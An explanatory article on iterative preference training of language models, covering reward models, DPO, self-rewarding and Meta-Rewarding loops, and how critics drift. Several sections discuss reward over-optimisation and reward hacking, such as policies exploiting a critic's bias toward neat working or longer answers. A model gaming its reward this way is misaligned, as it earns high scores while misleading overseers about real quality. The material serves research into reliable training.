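# How critic models relabel preference data in repeated self-improvement, and how reward models drift

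## What are preference pairs, critics and reward models, and how do they form a loop?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. At that point it will continue a question as readily as answer it. Developers then train it further to give answers that people find useful. Much of this later work, known as post-training, uses pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one marked. People did the marking in early systems, but according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a strong model now does it in most of the popular datasets.

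A developer can also repeat the procedure. The trained model writes a new batch of answers, a person or an automated system marks them, and the model trains on the new marks. Each round starts from the previous round's model, so a mistake in the marks can carry forward. How far it carries depends on who or what does the marking and whether the marker changes between rounds.

### How a mark becomes a training signal

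A preference pair consists of a prompt (the text that a model receives), two responses to it, and a judge's mark showing which response is accepted and which is rejected. Many papers write "chosen" instead of "accepted". For example, a prompt might ask how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 16:20. One response gives 90 minutes and shows no working. Another gives 70 minutes and sets out three tidy lines of arithmetic. The judge marks the first as accepted and the second as rejected.

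The model in training is the policy. Formally, a policy is a probability distribution over all the responses it could write to a prompt. Where a model does the judging, that model is the critic, whether it writes out a verdict, gives each response a score or simply picks one of the two. (Reinforcement learning also has a network called a critic, which predicts future reward. That is a different thing.)

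The mark alone is thin evidence. It records which response won, with nothing about the margin or the reason. To learn from it, researchers assume that each response has a hidden score and that the marks are a noisy reflection of those scores. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

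Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the 90-minute response scores one point above the 70-minute one, the probability that a judge prefers it is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%.

A reward model is a critic that produces such a score. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small output layer that gives a single number for a prompt and response. They then adjust it to make the recorded marks as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all the pairs, the average of

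$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

where $y^{+}$ is the accepted response and $y^{-}$ the rejected one. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is large when the reward model has a pair the wrong way round and small when it has the pair right by a wide margin.

| Accepted score minus rejected score | Probability that the accepted response wins | Loss on the pair |
|---|---|---|
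| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

How well a score gap predicts which response is preferred depends on how noisy the judges are. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the gap by a noise scale before applying the logistic function. With a noise scale of 2, a one-point gap gives the higher-scored response only a 62% chance of being preferred.

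The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 1 and 0 produce the same probability as scores of 101 and 100. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy. A reward model's scores therefore have no natural zero. If the average score rises from 2.0 in one round to 2.6 in the next, and the two rounds used different reward models, the rise is not by itself evidence of improvement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) handles this by shifting each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero.

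### Training the policy on scores or on pairs

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy towards high scores. In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Nearly everyone adds a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

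In this expression, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the policy's responses. The second term is the KL penalty. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ scales the penalty. If the policy gives a response a probability of 4% and the reference model gives it 1%, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 1.39. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty lowers that response's reward by about 0.14 points.

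According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty is crude, though, because it measures how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

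Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The argument by which Rafailov and colleagues derived it is short. For any reward $r$, the policy that does best on the penalised objective is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so the ideal policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

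$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, the term cancels. Putting the remainder into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)} \right)$$

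Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, and the other symbols are as before. The quantity $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward. It is the policy's own score for a response, based on how much more probable the response is under the policy than under the reference model.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a preference probability of 50%. Suppose training then triples the probability of the 90-minute response and halves that of the 70-minute one. The gap in log-ratios is log 6, or 1.79. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that is a reward gap of 0.18, which raises the preference probability to only about 54%. Reaching 73% would take a combined shift of roughly 22,000 to one. Because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (the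 word fragments a model writes one at a time), a change of about 5% in each of 200 tokens is enough to produce that shift.

Here too, the loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even when the accepted response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls further. Lambert describes this as a known weakness of the method.

The implicit reward matters for repeated training because it can rank new responses that no judge has marked. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses it to label responses for models too small to judge well in words. So a policy trained with DPO always contains a critic, whether or not anyone uses it, and each further round of training changes that critic.

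### One round of the loop

Methods differ in detail, but each round follows the same basic steps. The sequence below broadly follows the algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), but also covers DPO.

1. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A judge compares the responses to each prompt and marks one as accepted and one as rejected. The judge may be a critic, a person or an automatic check.
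3. The developers assemble a training set, either from the new pairs alone or from the new pairs together with those of earlier rounds. They may relabel the older ones, which means letting a newer critic assign the marks again.
4. If the critic is to change, it trains now, on this set or on other evidence.
5. The policy trains, by reinforcement learning against the reward model's score or by DPO on the pairs.
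6. The new policy goes back to step 1.

Steps 5 and 3 each involve a choice that affects everything after it. In step 5, the policy can continue from its latest version or start again from the original checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and train against the newer critic. Continuing saves work but keeps any flaws the policy has already learned. In step 3, the developers could reuse an old set of marked pairs instead of collecting fresh responses. This also saves work, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that it freezes both the feedback and the range of responses the feedback covers, while the policy keeps changing. Wolf and colleagues describe the same problem for the reward model, which has to score text unlike any it was trained on as training changes the policy's responses.

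### Three arrangements for the critic

Wang, He and colleagues write a single loss that covers all these methods. The policy trains the same way in each, and the methods differ only in the function that decides which response wins. That decision can come from people, a strong outside model such as GPT-4, or the policy itself. Most of the published work uses one of three arrangements, which differ in who or what judges the responses and whether the critic changes between rounds.

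In the simplest loop, a frozen critic labels new responses each round. The policy and the preference pairs change between rounds, but the critic keeps the same strengths and blind spots. This loop doesn't update a reward model, although a paper may use "updated preferences" to mean new labels from the same critic.

Another arrangement retrains the critic on outside evidence, meaning information about quality that comes from human labels, software tests, known answers, or results in an environment rather than from the loop's own models. Iterated RLHF is an example. In each round, people compare the current policy's responses, and the developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. In most experiments, a large model stands in for the people. Wolf and colleagues train each reward model from the same base model, so "updating the reward model" means fitting a new one to a larger or more recent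 set of outside labels. These labels can give the reward model information that no model in the loop had before.

The remaining arrangement updates the critic from its own judgements, or from those of a sibling (a copy or an earlier version of the same model). *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-rewarding training, in which one model both writes the responses and scores them, so training the policy also trains the critic. Their reason for combining the two is that a separate frozen reward model cannot improve as the policy does. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, also trains the model's judging directly. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reason is that a judge that does not improve eventually provides little useful training signal and becomes easy to exploit. In this setting, "updating the reward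 model" may mean only that the critic's weights have changed, with no guarantee that the update added new information about quality.

The same phrase can therefore mean a new set of marks, a new fit to human labels or a side effect of training the policy. If updating helps in one arrangement, that is weak evidence that it helps in the others.

Many methods that train a critic on its own labels still start from human-labelled examples, or use prompts or scoring formats that people wrote. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* sorts such critics by the evidence they still depend on, which seems more useful than asking whether a method is "self-improving".

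### Exploitation and drift

Training raises a score called the proxy reward, which only approximates the quality people want. The gold reward is the better measure of quality that the proxy stands in for, but the term has two uses. Aouad and colleagues use it for a reward that encodes what people actually prefer, which nobody ever observes. In experiments, it is usually a substitute that can be measured. Gao and colleagues, for example, use a large fixed reward model in place of human judges, train smaller reward models on its labels, and treat the large model's score as the truth. This makes the gap between proxy and gold easy to measure, but the gold score reflects human preferences only as well as the large model does.

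Outside evidence is also a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about answer checkers, which test the final result but not the reasoning that led to it. A checker would accept "90 minutes" even if the reasoning before it were nonsense.

Over-optimisation means raising the proxy reward past the point where the gold reward stops rising or starts to fall. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, as Lambert explains, the policy gets better at what the reward model measures on both old and new prompts, but that measure is wrong.

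A critic's scores can become less reliable even if the critic never changes. Suppose a frozen critic has always scored tidy working slightly too high. In round one this hardly matters, because few responses show tidy working. Training then favors the responses that do, and by round four the policy adds three neat lines of arithmetic to every answer, right or wrong. The critic still gives the original pair the same scores as before. This is exploitation, in which the policy shifts toward responses that an unchanged critic scores unreliably.

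Drift is a change in the critic's judgements over rounds that takes them further from actual task success. In the train example, the critic ranks the correct response above the incorrect one in round one. By round four, after training on marks that were biased towards tidy working, it ranks the same two responses the other way round.

A critic can change without getting worse. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats an evolving evaluator as an ordinary design feature and reserves the term "judge collapse" for when the judge stops distinguishing good from bad or learns shortcuts. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a silent change in a judge by giving the same model a stricter scoring prompt. If the stricter judge took one point off every response, the averages would drop but every accepted response would stay accepted, so the strictness does damage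 only if it lowers some scores more than others.

The word "drift" has other uses in this literature. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a true score that falls round after round while the score on a fixed test rises, which is closer to exploitation as described above. Elsewhere it often means the policy's movement away from the reference model, which the KL penalty limits.

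Exploitation and drift can look identical from inside a loop, since both can raise the critic's scores while real success falls. Comparing critics from different rounds on the same stored set of pairs helps distinguish them. If the round-one and round-four critics label those pairs the same way, the critic has not drifted on those pairs, and the problem lies in the policy's new responses. Checking the critic against outside labels on fresh responses does not distinguish the two, because even a frozen critic can lose accuracy as the policy produces responses unlike those the critic was trained on. Both failures can also occur together. Wang, Tian and colleagues hypothesize that policies and evaluators that keep adapting to each other often settle into shared blind spots.

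The distinction between drift and exploitation matters in practice because the remedies conflict. Freezing the critic prevents drift but does not stop the policy from exploiting it. Retraining the critic on the policy's latest responses can fix the weakness the policy was exploiting, provided the new labels are sound. But if the critic itself produces those labels, retraining can cause it to drift.

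## How does a critic choose the accepted and rejected responses in each round?

A critic influences the policy only through the pairs it produces, so how it chooses them matters a good deal. Most loops in which a model judges its own work still choose pairs roughly as Yuan and colleagues did when they introduced self-rewarding training in 2024. The name slightly overstates the model's independence, since people and outside models are involved at several points in the procedure.

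### The self-rewarding procedure

The researchers started with Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, before any post-training. They first fine-tuned it on two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. One set had 3,200 prompts with highly ranked human answers, and the other had 1,630 examples of judging responses. Open Assistant has no written verdicts, so the researchers had a model trained only on the first set write verdicts and scores, then kept those that put the responses in the same order as the human ranking. Training on both sets produced M1, a model that could answer prompts and judge responses.

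From there, each round runs as follows.

1. A separate, fixed model (Llama 2-Chat 70B) writes new prompts in the style of the seed examples.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ.
3. The same model judges each response on a five-point scale in which the points add up. A response earns one point for relevance, a second for addressing a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth is for a clear, well-organised answer from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth for an expert answer tailored to the user, with nothing extraneous. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total.
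4. The model judges every response three times. The average of the three totals is the response's score.
5. The highest-scoring response becomes the accepted one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. If those two scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair.
6. The model trains on the pairs with DPO, and the new model takes over both jobs in the next round.

M1 produced 3,964 pairs, which trained M2, and M2 produced the 6,942 pairs that trained M3.

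The wording of the judging prompt affected the critic's agreement with people far more than any later round of training did. Yuan and colleagues tried two prompts on the model fine-tuned only on the 3,200 answers. With the additive scale, its scores ranked pairs of responses as people did 65.1% of the time, compared with 26.6% for an earlier prompt that described the five grades as a multiple-choice list.

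When the researchers left out the judging examples, the model often failed to give a score in the right format, and the scores it did give mostly converged on 4. Responses with tied scores produce no pairs, so the same number of prompts yielded only 541 pairs in the first round of self-labelling and 429 in the second.

Averaging three judgements makes ties rarer and reduces noise, but the remaining noise can still look like a clear preference. Suppose four responses are equally good, and each judgement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The average of three judgements then has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.58 points, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest of the four averages is about 1.2 points. This gap is due entirely to chance, because picking the highest and lowest averages also picks out the largest errors.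 Averaging does not reduce errors that all three judgements share, such as a critic's tendency to overrate tidy working.

The rejected response is a useful part of the pair. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned on 11,254 responses that had scored a perfect 5, with no rejected responses, the resulting model won 29% of its comparisons against the baseline and lost 30%.

The loop's own critic chose the preference pairs, but a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude 2, helped the researchers choose which version of the policy to keep. During DPO training, they saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, and Claude 2 compared each checkpoint's answers on 253 prompts with those of the previous one. The researchers used these comparisons to decide when to stop training.

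### Two rounds of self-labelling, and what they changed

Yuan and colleagues count M1 as the first of three iterations, although M1 was trained only on the seed data. The table therefore covers two rounds of training on scores the model gave its own responses.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
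| Average response length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.51% | 54.51% | 53.13% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |

The win rate doubled on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Responses also grew to more than twice their original length, and the researchers acknowledge that judges tend to rate longer answers higher. In a blind human evaluation, the later models beat the baseline by wider margins, but it covered only 50 prompts and the researchers did the judging themselves.

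A later replication makes length a less likely explanation. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran the same method for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and newer model. The model's raw win rate rose from 5.96% to 19.69%, and its length-corrected win rate rose from 8.73% to 19.92%, so most of the gain remained after correcting for length.

The critic's improvement is harder to interpret. Adding the judging examples, which embody human rankings, raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-labelling added three more points. The researchers suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following the instruction to judge. That may be right, but the test used human-written responses from Open Assistant, whereas inside the loop the critic judges the policy's own responses,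 which were getting longer and presumably less like the test set. The accepted response also depends on which responses the critic scores highest. Of the responses it scored a perfect 5, people had ranked 41.5% first for M1, 44.3% for M2 and 43.2% for M3.

Scores fell slightly on the two benchmarks with known answers, ARC-Challenge and GSM8K. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the Open Assistant prompts, which give little practice in such tasks. The ARC-Challenge result is weaker evidence than the GSM8K result because the test is scored on which listed option the model assigns the highest probability, not on a written answer. The decline is not inevitable, since both scores rose slightly in the replication on Llama 3.1 8B, from 53.1% to 53.8% on ARC-Challenge and from 53.0% to 55.0% on GSM8K.

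Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary. They had not tried more iterations or other models, and they left open whether the policy could learn to exploit its own judging and whether the method was safe. Meta-Rewarding later added training for the judge itself, and Wang, Wang and colleagues found that the accepted and rejected responses grow more alike over the rounds. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. Their proof uses the model's own log-probability for a response as the reward, so the theorem describes a model becoming more consistent with itself, which can happen even when the model is confidently wrong.

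### When a newer critic scores the same four responses

In this example, the policy has written four responses to the question about the train that leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 16:20. The scores below are invented, and each is the average of three judgements.

| Response | Round-one critic | Round-two critic |
|---|---|---|
| A: 90 minutes, no working | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| B: 70 minutes, three tidy lines of arithmetic | 4.33 (accepted) | 1.67 (rejected) |
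| C: 90 minutes, one line of working | 4.00 | 4.67 (accepted) |
| D: advice to check the timetable, no figure | 1.67 (rejected) | 2.33 |

The round-one critic accepts B and rejects D, so DPO would teach the policy to prefer a neat wrong answer to an evasive one. The round-two critic accepts C and rejects B, so the policy would now learn to avoid B.

The two critics rank A, C and D in the same order but disagree on three of the six possible pairs, the ones that include B. Picking only the best and worst responses makes the training pair very sensitive to a misjudgement of a single response if that response lands at either end of the ranking. If the critics had disagreed only about the order of the two middle responses, they would have chosen the same training pair. The average score fell from 3.25 to 3.00 even though the second critic is plainly better.

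It is clear only because the journey does take 90 minutes. If the two columns were swapped, the same numbers would describe drift, so we can't tell from the scores alone which critic is right.

The new critic's choice also depends on which responses the developers kept from round one. If they stored all four, the critic can pick C over B. If they stored only the pair, C, the best response, is no longer available, and the critic must choose between B and D. It will accept D, which contains no answer. That choice is defensible, since giving no answer is arguably better than answering 70 minutes, but D is a poor example for the model to learn from.

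### Stored responses and fresh ones

Relabelling, strictly speaking, means rescoring the same responses, which the self-rewarding procedure never does. In round two, the new model writes four new responses to each new prompt and judges those. M3 started from M2 and trained on M2's pairs, and M1's scores were not revisited. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the survey cited earlier, accordingly describes iterative DPO as on-policy, meaning that the training data come from the current policy.

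Fresh responses reflect what the policy does now, including any bad habit that the last round encouraged. If training on the pair of B and D has made neat wrong answers more common, the round-two critic will judge more of them and can mark them down. But this correction is indirect and comes only after the policy has learned the mistake. Relabelling stored responses removes the mistaken mark itself. This matters when the developers train on an accumulated set, where the old mark would otherwise keep pushing the policy towards B.

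The clearest case for rescoring old data comes from robotics. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) trains simulated robots from the preferences of a teacher, who watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. A reward model learns from these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, where a clip's score is the sum of its predicted rewards. The robot's policy then learns to earn high predicted rewards.

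To save time, the policy learns off-policy, training repeatedly on a large store of past experience called a replay buffer. Each record holds a situation, the action the robot took, what happened next, and the reward that the reward model predicted. But the reward model changes as the teacher answers more questions, so without correction the buffer would fill with rewards from many versions of the model. The same movement might have a high reward in an early record and a low one in a later record, and the network that predicts future reward would have to fit both.

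*PEBBLE* addresses this by running the new reward model over the entire store after every update and overwriting the old rewards. This needs no further answers from the teacher. It also leaves the teacher's earlier choices unchanged, because only the model's prediction for each step of behaviour changes.

The researchers tested the effect of rescoring by training a simulated four-legged robot to walk with and without it, using 1,400 questions to the teacher and ten runs of each variant. The robot learned markedly better with rescoring than with the outdated rewards. This result covers one task and is reported as learning curves, with no single summary figure. The teacher was also a program that preferred whichever clip earned more of the task's true reward, so each new version of the reward model was based on more correct information than the last. Such simulated teachers are common in this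 field. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 studies of preference learning and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the studies' own authors.

Whether rescoring is worthwhile therefore depends on what the critic has learned since it last scored the data. In *PEBBLE*, it has learned from new outside evidence, but in a self-rewarding loop it has learned from its own earlier scores, so rescoring could just as easily spread an error as remove it.

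Language-model loops that use DPO can more easily skip rescoring, because DPO uses only the order of the two responses in a pair, and a single critic judges both. Old and new pairs may disagree, but the scores within each pair are on the same scale. Comparing a stored score with a new one would mix scales. In the train example, B's old score of 4.33 would beat A's new score of 3.33, even though the newer critic prefers A.

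### Marks that come from where a response came from

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, proposed SPIN, which labels responses by their source and so doesn't need a critic to compare them. The accepted response is the reference answer from an existing fine-tuning dataset, and the rejected response is the one the previous round's model wrote for the same prompt. The new model trains on these pairs with a loss that closely resembles DPO's, then writes the rejected responses for the next round.

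Under idealised assumptions, one round of SPIN changes the policy according to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy after round $t$, $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of the reference answers, and $\lambda$ controls the size of the step, much as $\beta$ does in DPO. If a response has a probability of 4% in the data and 1% under the policy, and $\lambda$ is 2, its probability doubles, before an adjustment that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Once the policy matches the data, the ratio is 1 for every response and nothing moves. The reference answers thus set a ceiling, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

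The SPIN paper tested the method on a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, with 50,000 prompts. The model's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks, rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero, as the formula predicts. Although the paper describes its reference answers as human data, they came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI's models generated, so the outside evidence in this experiment was text from a stronger model.

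Fixed accepted responses work as long as they are better than what the policy writes, which stops being true once the policy is strong enough. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran SPIN on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using replies that had satisfied real chatbot users as the accepted responses. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, the model scored 49.11 after a short warm-up stage, 42.86 after one round of SPIN and 37.86 after two. The researchers suspect that the fixed replies had become outdated. Some were probably worse than the policy's own responses, in which case the accepted and rejected labels were reversed for those pairs.

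Their own method, DRIFT (an acronym unrelated to critic drift), reverses the arrangement. The rejected response is one that a real user complained about. The accepted response is a new one from the current policy, which sees the complaint and an instruction to do better. In a five-round comparison on the same 7B model, SPIN and a form of iterative DPO both scored highest after the first round and then declined. DRIFT's score rose to 52.47 by round four and slipped to 51.22 in round five. Like SPIN, DRIFT has no critic to check each pair. It assumes that the new response is better than the one the user complained about. For a policy that keeps improving, this is safer than assuming that an old response is better than a new one.

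### Why the two sides grow alike

In a self-rewarding loop, both responses in each pair come from the same model. As that model improves, its best and worst responses both get better. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured this effect in their four-round run on Llama 3.1 8B. They had GPT-4o-mini, a fixed outside model, score the accepted and rejected responses with the five-point prompt. The score gap shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two responses became more similar.

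The way DPO learns explains why this could matter. For one pair, the gradient of the loss (the direction and size of the change that training makes, with the sign reversed) is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\Big[\nabla \log \pi(y^{+}\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^{-}\mid x)\Big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the gap in implicit reward between the accepted and rejected responses. The factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ lies between 0 and 1, and is large when the policy has the pair the wrong way round. The bracket sets the direction. Its first term makes the accepted response more probable and its second makes the rejected one less so. If the two responses are near-paraphrases, whatever raises the probability of one also raises that of the other, and the two terms almost cancel. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that the bracket can be no larger than a constant times the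 distance between the two internal representations.

They call this a collapse of training, which is a stronger claim than their results support. The win rate of ordinary self-rewarding rose in each of the four rounds, from 10.99% to 15.71%, 17.08% and 19.69%. The later gains are smaller than the first, but the gradient would also shrink if the model were running out of things to learn from its data. The score gap could also have shrunk because the critic became worse at telling good responses from bad. Its accepted and rejected picks would then look more alike to an outside judge, even if the policy's responses varied as much as ever. The growing similarity of the representations suggests that the responses themselves became more alike, but the experiment does not separate the two causes.

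Their remedy, Temporal Self-Rewarding, takes the two sides from different generations of the model. Each round uses 5,000 prompts and has two phases.

In the first phase, the current model and the initial model from before the first round each write seven responses to every prompt. The current model scores all fourteen, so old scores aren't mixed with new ones. The current model's highest-scoring response becomes the accepted response, and the lowest-scoring of all fourteen, from either model, becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.

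In the second phase, the future model writes seven more responses to each prompt, and the current model scores them. If the best new response scores higher than the accepted one, it becomes the accepted response, while the rejected response stays the same. The current model then trains on the resulting pairs to become the next round's model, and the temporary future model is not used again.

Wang, Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of their method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, because each round of their method involves two DPO runs. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates for each method's best round, with GPT-4o as the judge.

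| Model | Self-rewarding | Temporal | Self-rewarding, length-corrected | Temporal, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.42% | 8.20% | 3.37% | 3.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.69% | 29.44% | 19.92% | 27.94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.91% | 33.66% | 35.57% | 38.70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.14% | 35.90% | 21.53% | 34.01% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.58% | 35.16% | 25.48% | 30.58% |

The gains are large for the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On the 3B model, almost all of the gain disappears after correcting the score for length. On the 70B model, the gain is under one point before this correction and about three points after it, so the benefit may be smaller for models that are already strong. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the version presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds that the strategy also helped in online reinforcement learning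 on mathematics.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the old rejected responses. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.06% after four rounds of only the first phase, without the future model, against 29.44% for the full method with about the same amount of training. The length-corrected figures were 25.73% and 27.94%, respectively. A policy that already writes good responses can easily supply the accepted response but lacks a convincingly bad one to pair with it, which an earlier version of the policy can provide.

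Even with better pairing, results still depend on the quality of the judge. Wang, Wang and colleagues also replaced the model's own scores with those of Auto-J, a separate judging model. The 6-billion-parameter version gave results roughly comparable to self-judging, while the 13-billion-parameter version gave clearly better results for both ordinary self-rewarding and the temporal method.

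## How is the critic itself updated, and on what evidence?

When Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced their outside critic with a better one, the policy improved, which is a reason to train the critic as well. This requires a grade for each of the critic's judgements, and these grades are hard to obtain. In the published methods, they sometimes come from the critic itself and sometimes from a panel of mathematicians, and their source affects the result more than the training algorithm does.

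### Judging the judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) updates the critic almost entirely on the critic's own judgements. Ordinary self-rewarding trains the model only on pairs of responses, while Meta-Rewarding also trains it on pairs of judgements. The same model writes the responses, judges them, and then acts as a meta-judge, comparing two judgements of the same response and picking the more accurate one.

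The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, and fine-tuned it on the human-ranked judging examples that Yuan and colleagues had built. In each round, the model wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every response eleven times on the same five-point scale as before, making up to 385,000 judgements.

The judgement pairs come out of that pile as follows.

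1. For each prompt, the method takes the response whose scores vary most, since that is where the judge is least sure.
2. The meta-judge compares the judgements of that response two at a time. It sees the question, the response, both judgements and the five-point scale. It makes each comparison twice, with the order reversed, because language models often favour a text for its position.
3. Wins from the favoured position count for less. If the judgement shown first wins 60% of all comparisons, a win from first place counts 0.4 and a win from second place counts 0.6.
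4. The method turns the weighted wins into Elo scores, the kind of rating that chess players have.
5. The judgement with the highest rating becomes the accepted one and the judgement with the lowest rating the rejected one. The researchers discard the pair if the accepted judgement is too long, because the meta-judge has a taste for long judgements.

The rating step is the Bradley–Terry model again, with judgements in place of responses:

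$$\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{m,n} B_{mn} \log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$$

Here $\varepsilon_m$ is the rating of judgement $m$, and $B_{mn}$ is its weighted count of wins over judgement $n$. The model then trains by DPO on the judgement pairs and the response pairs together.

The researchers changed how they selected response pairs to stop answers from growing longer every round. A parameter $\rho$, expressed as a fraction of the range between the highest and lowest scores, sets how close to the top score a response must be to count as equally good. They accepted the shortest response in this top group and rejected the longest response within the same distance of the lowest score. If scores run from 2.5 to 4.5 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the accepted response is the shortest one scoring at least 3.7, and the rejected response is the longest one scoring at most 3.3. The researchers raised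 $\rho$ from 0 in the first round to 0.4 in the fourth, and the average response stayed close to 2,000 characters.

The experiment ran for four rounds, alongside an ordinary self-rewarding loop with the same kind of length rule. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, where the original model scored 22.92%.

| | Self-rewarding with length rule | Meta-Rewarding |
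|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% |
| Round 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% |
| Round 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% |
| Round 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% |

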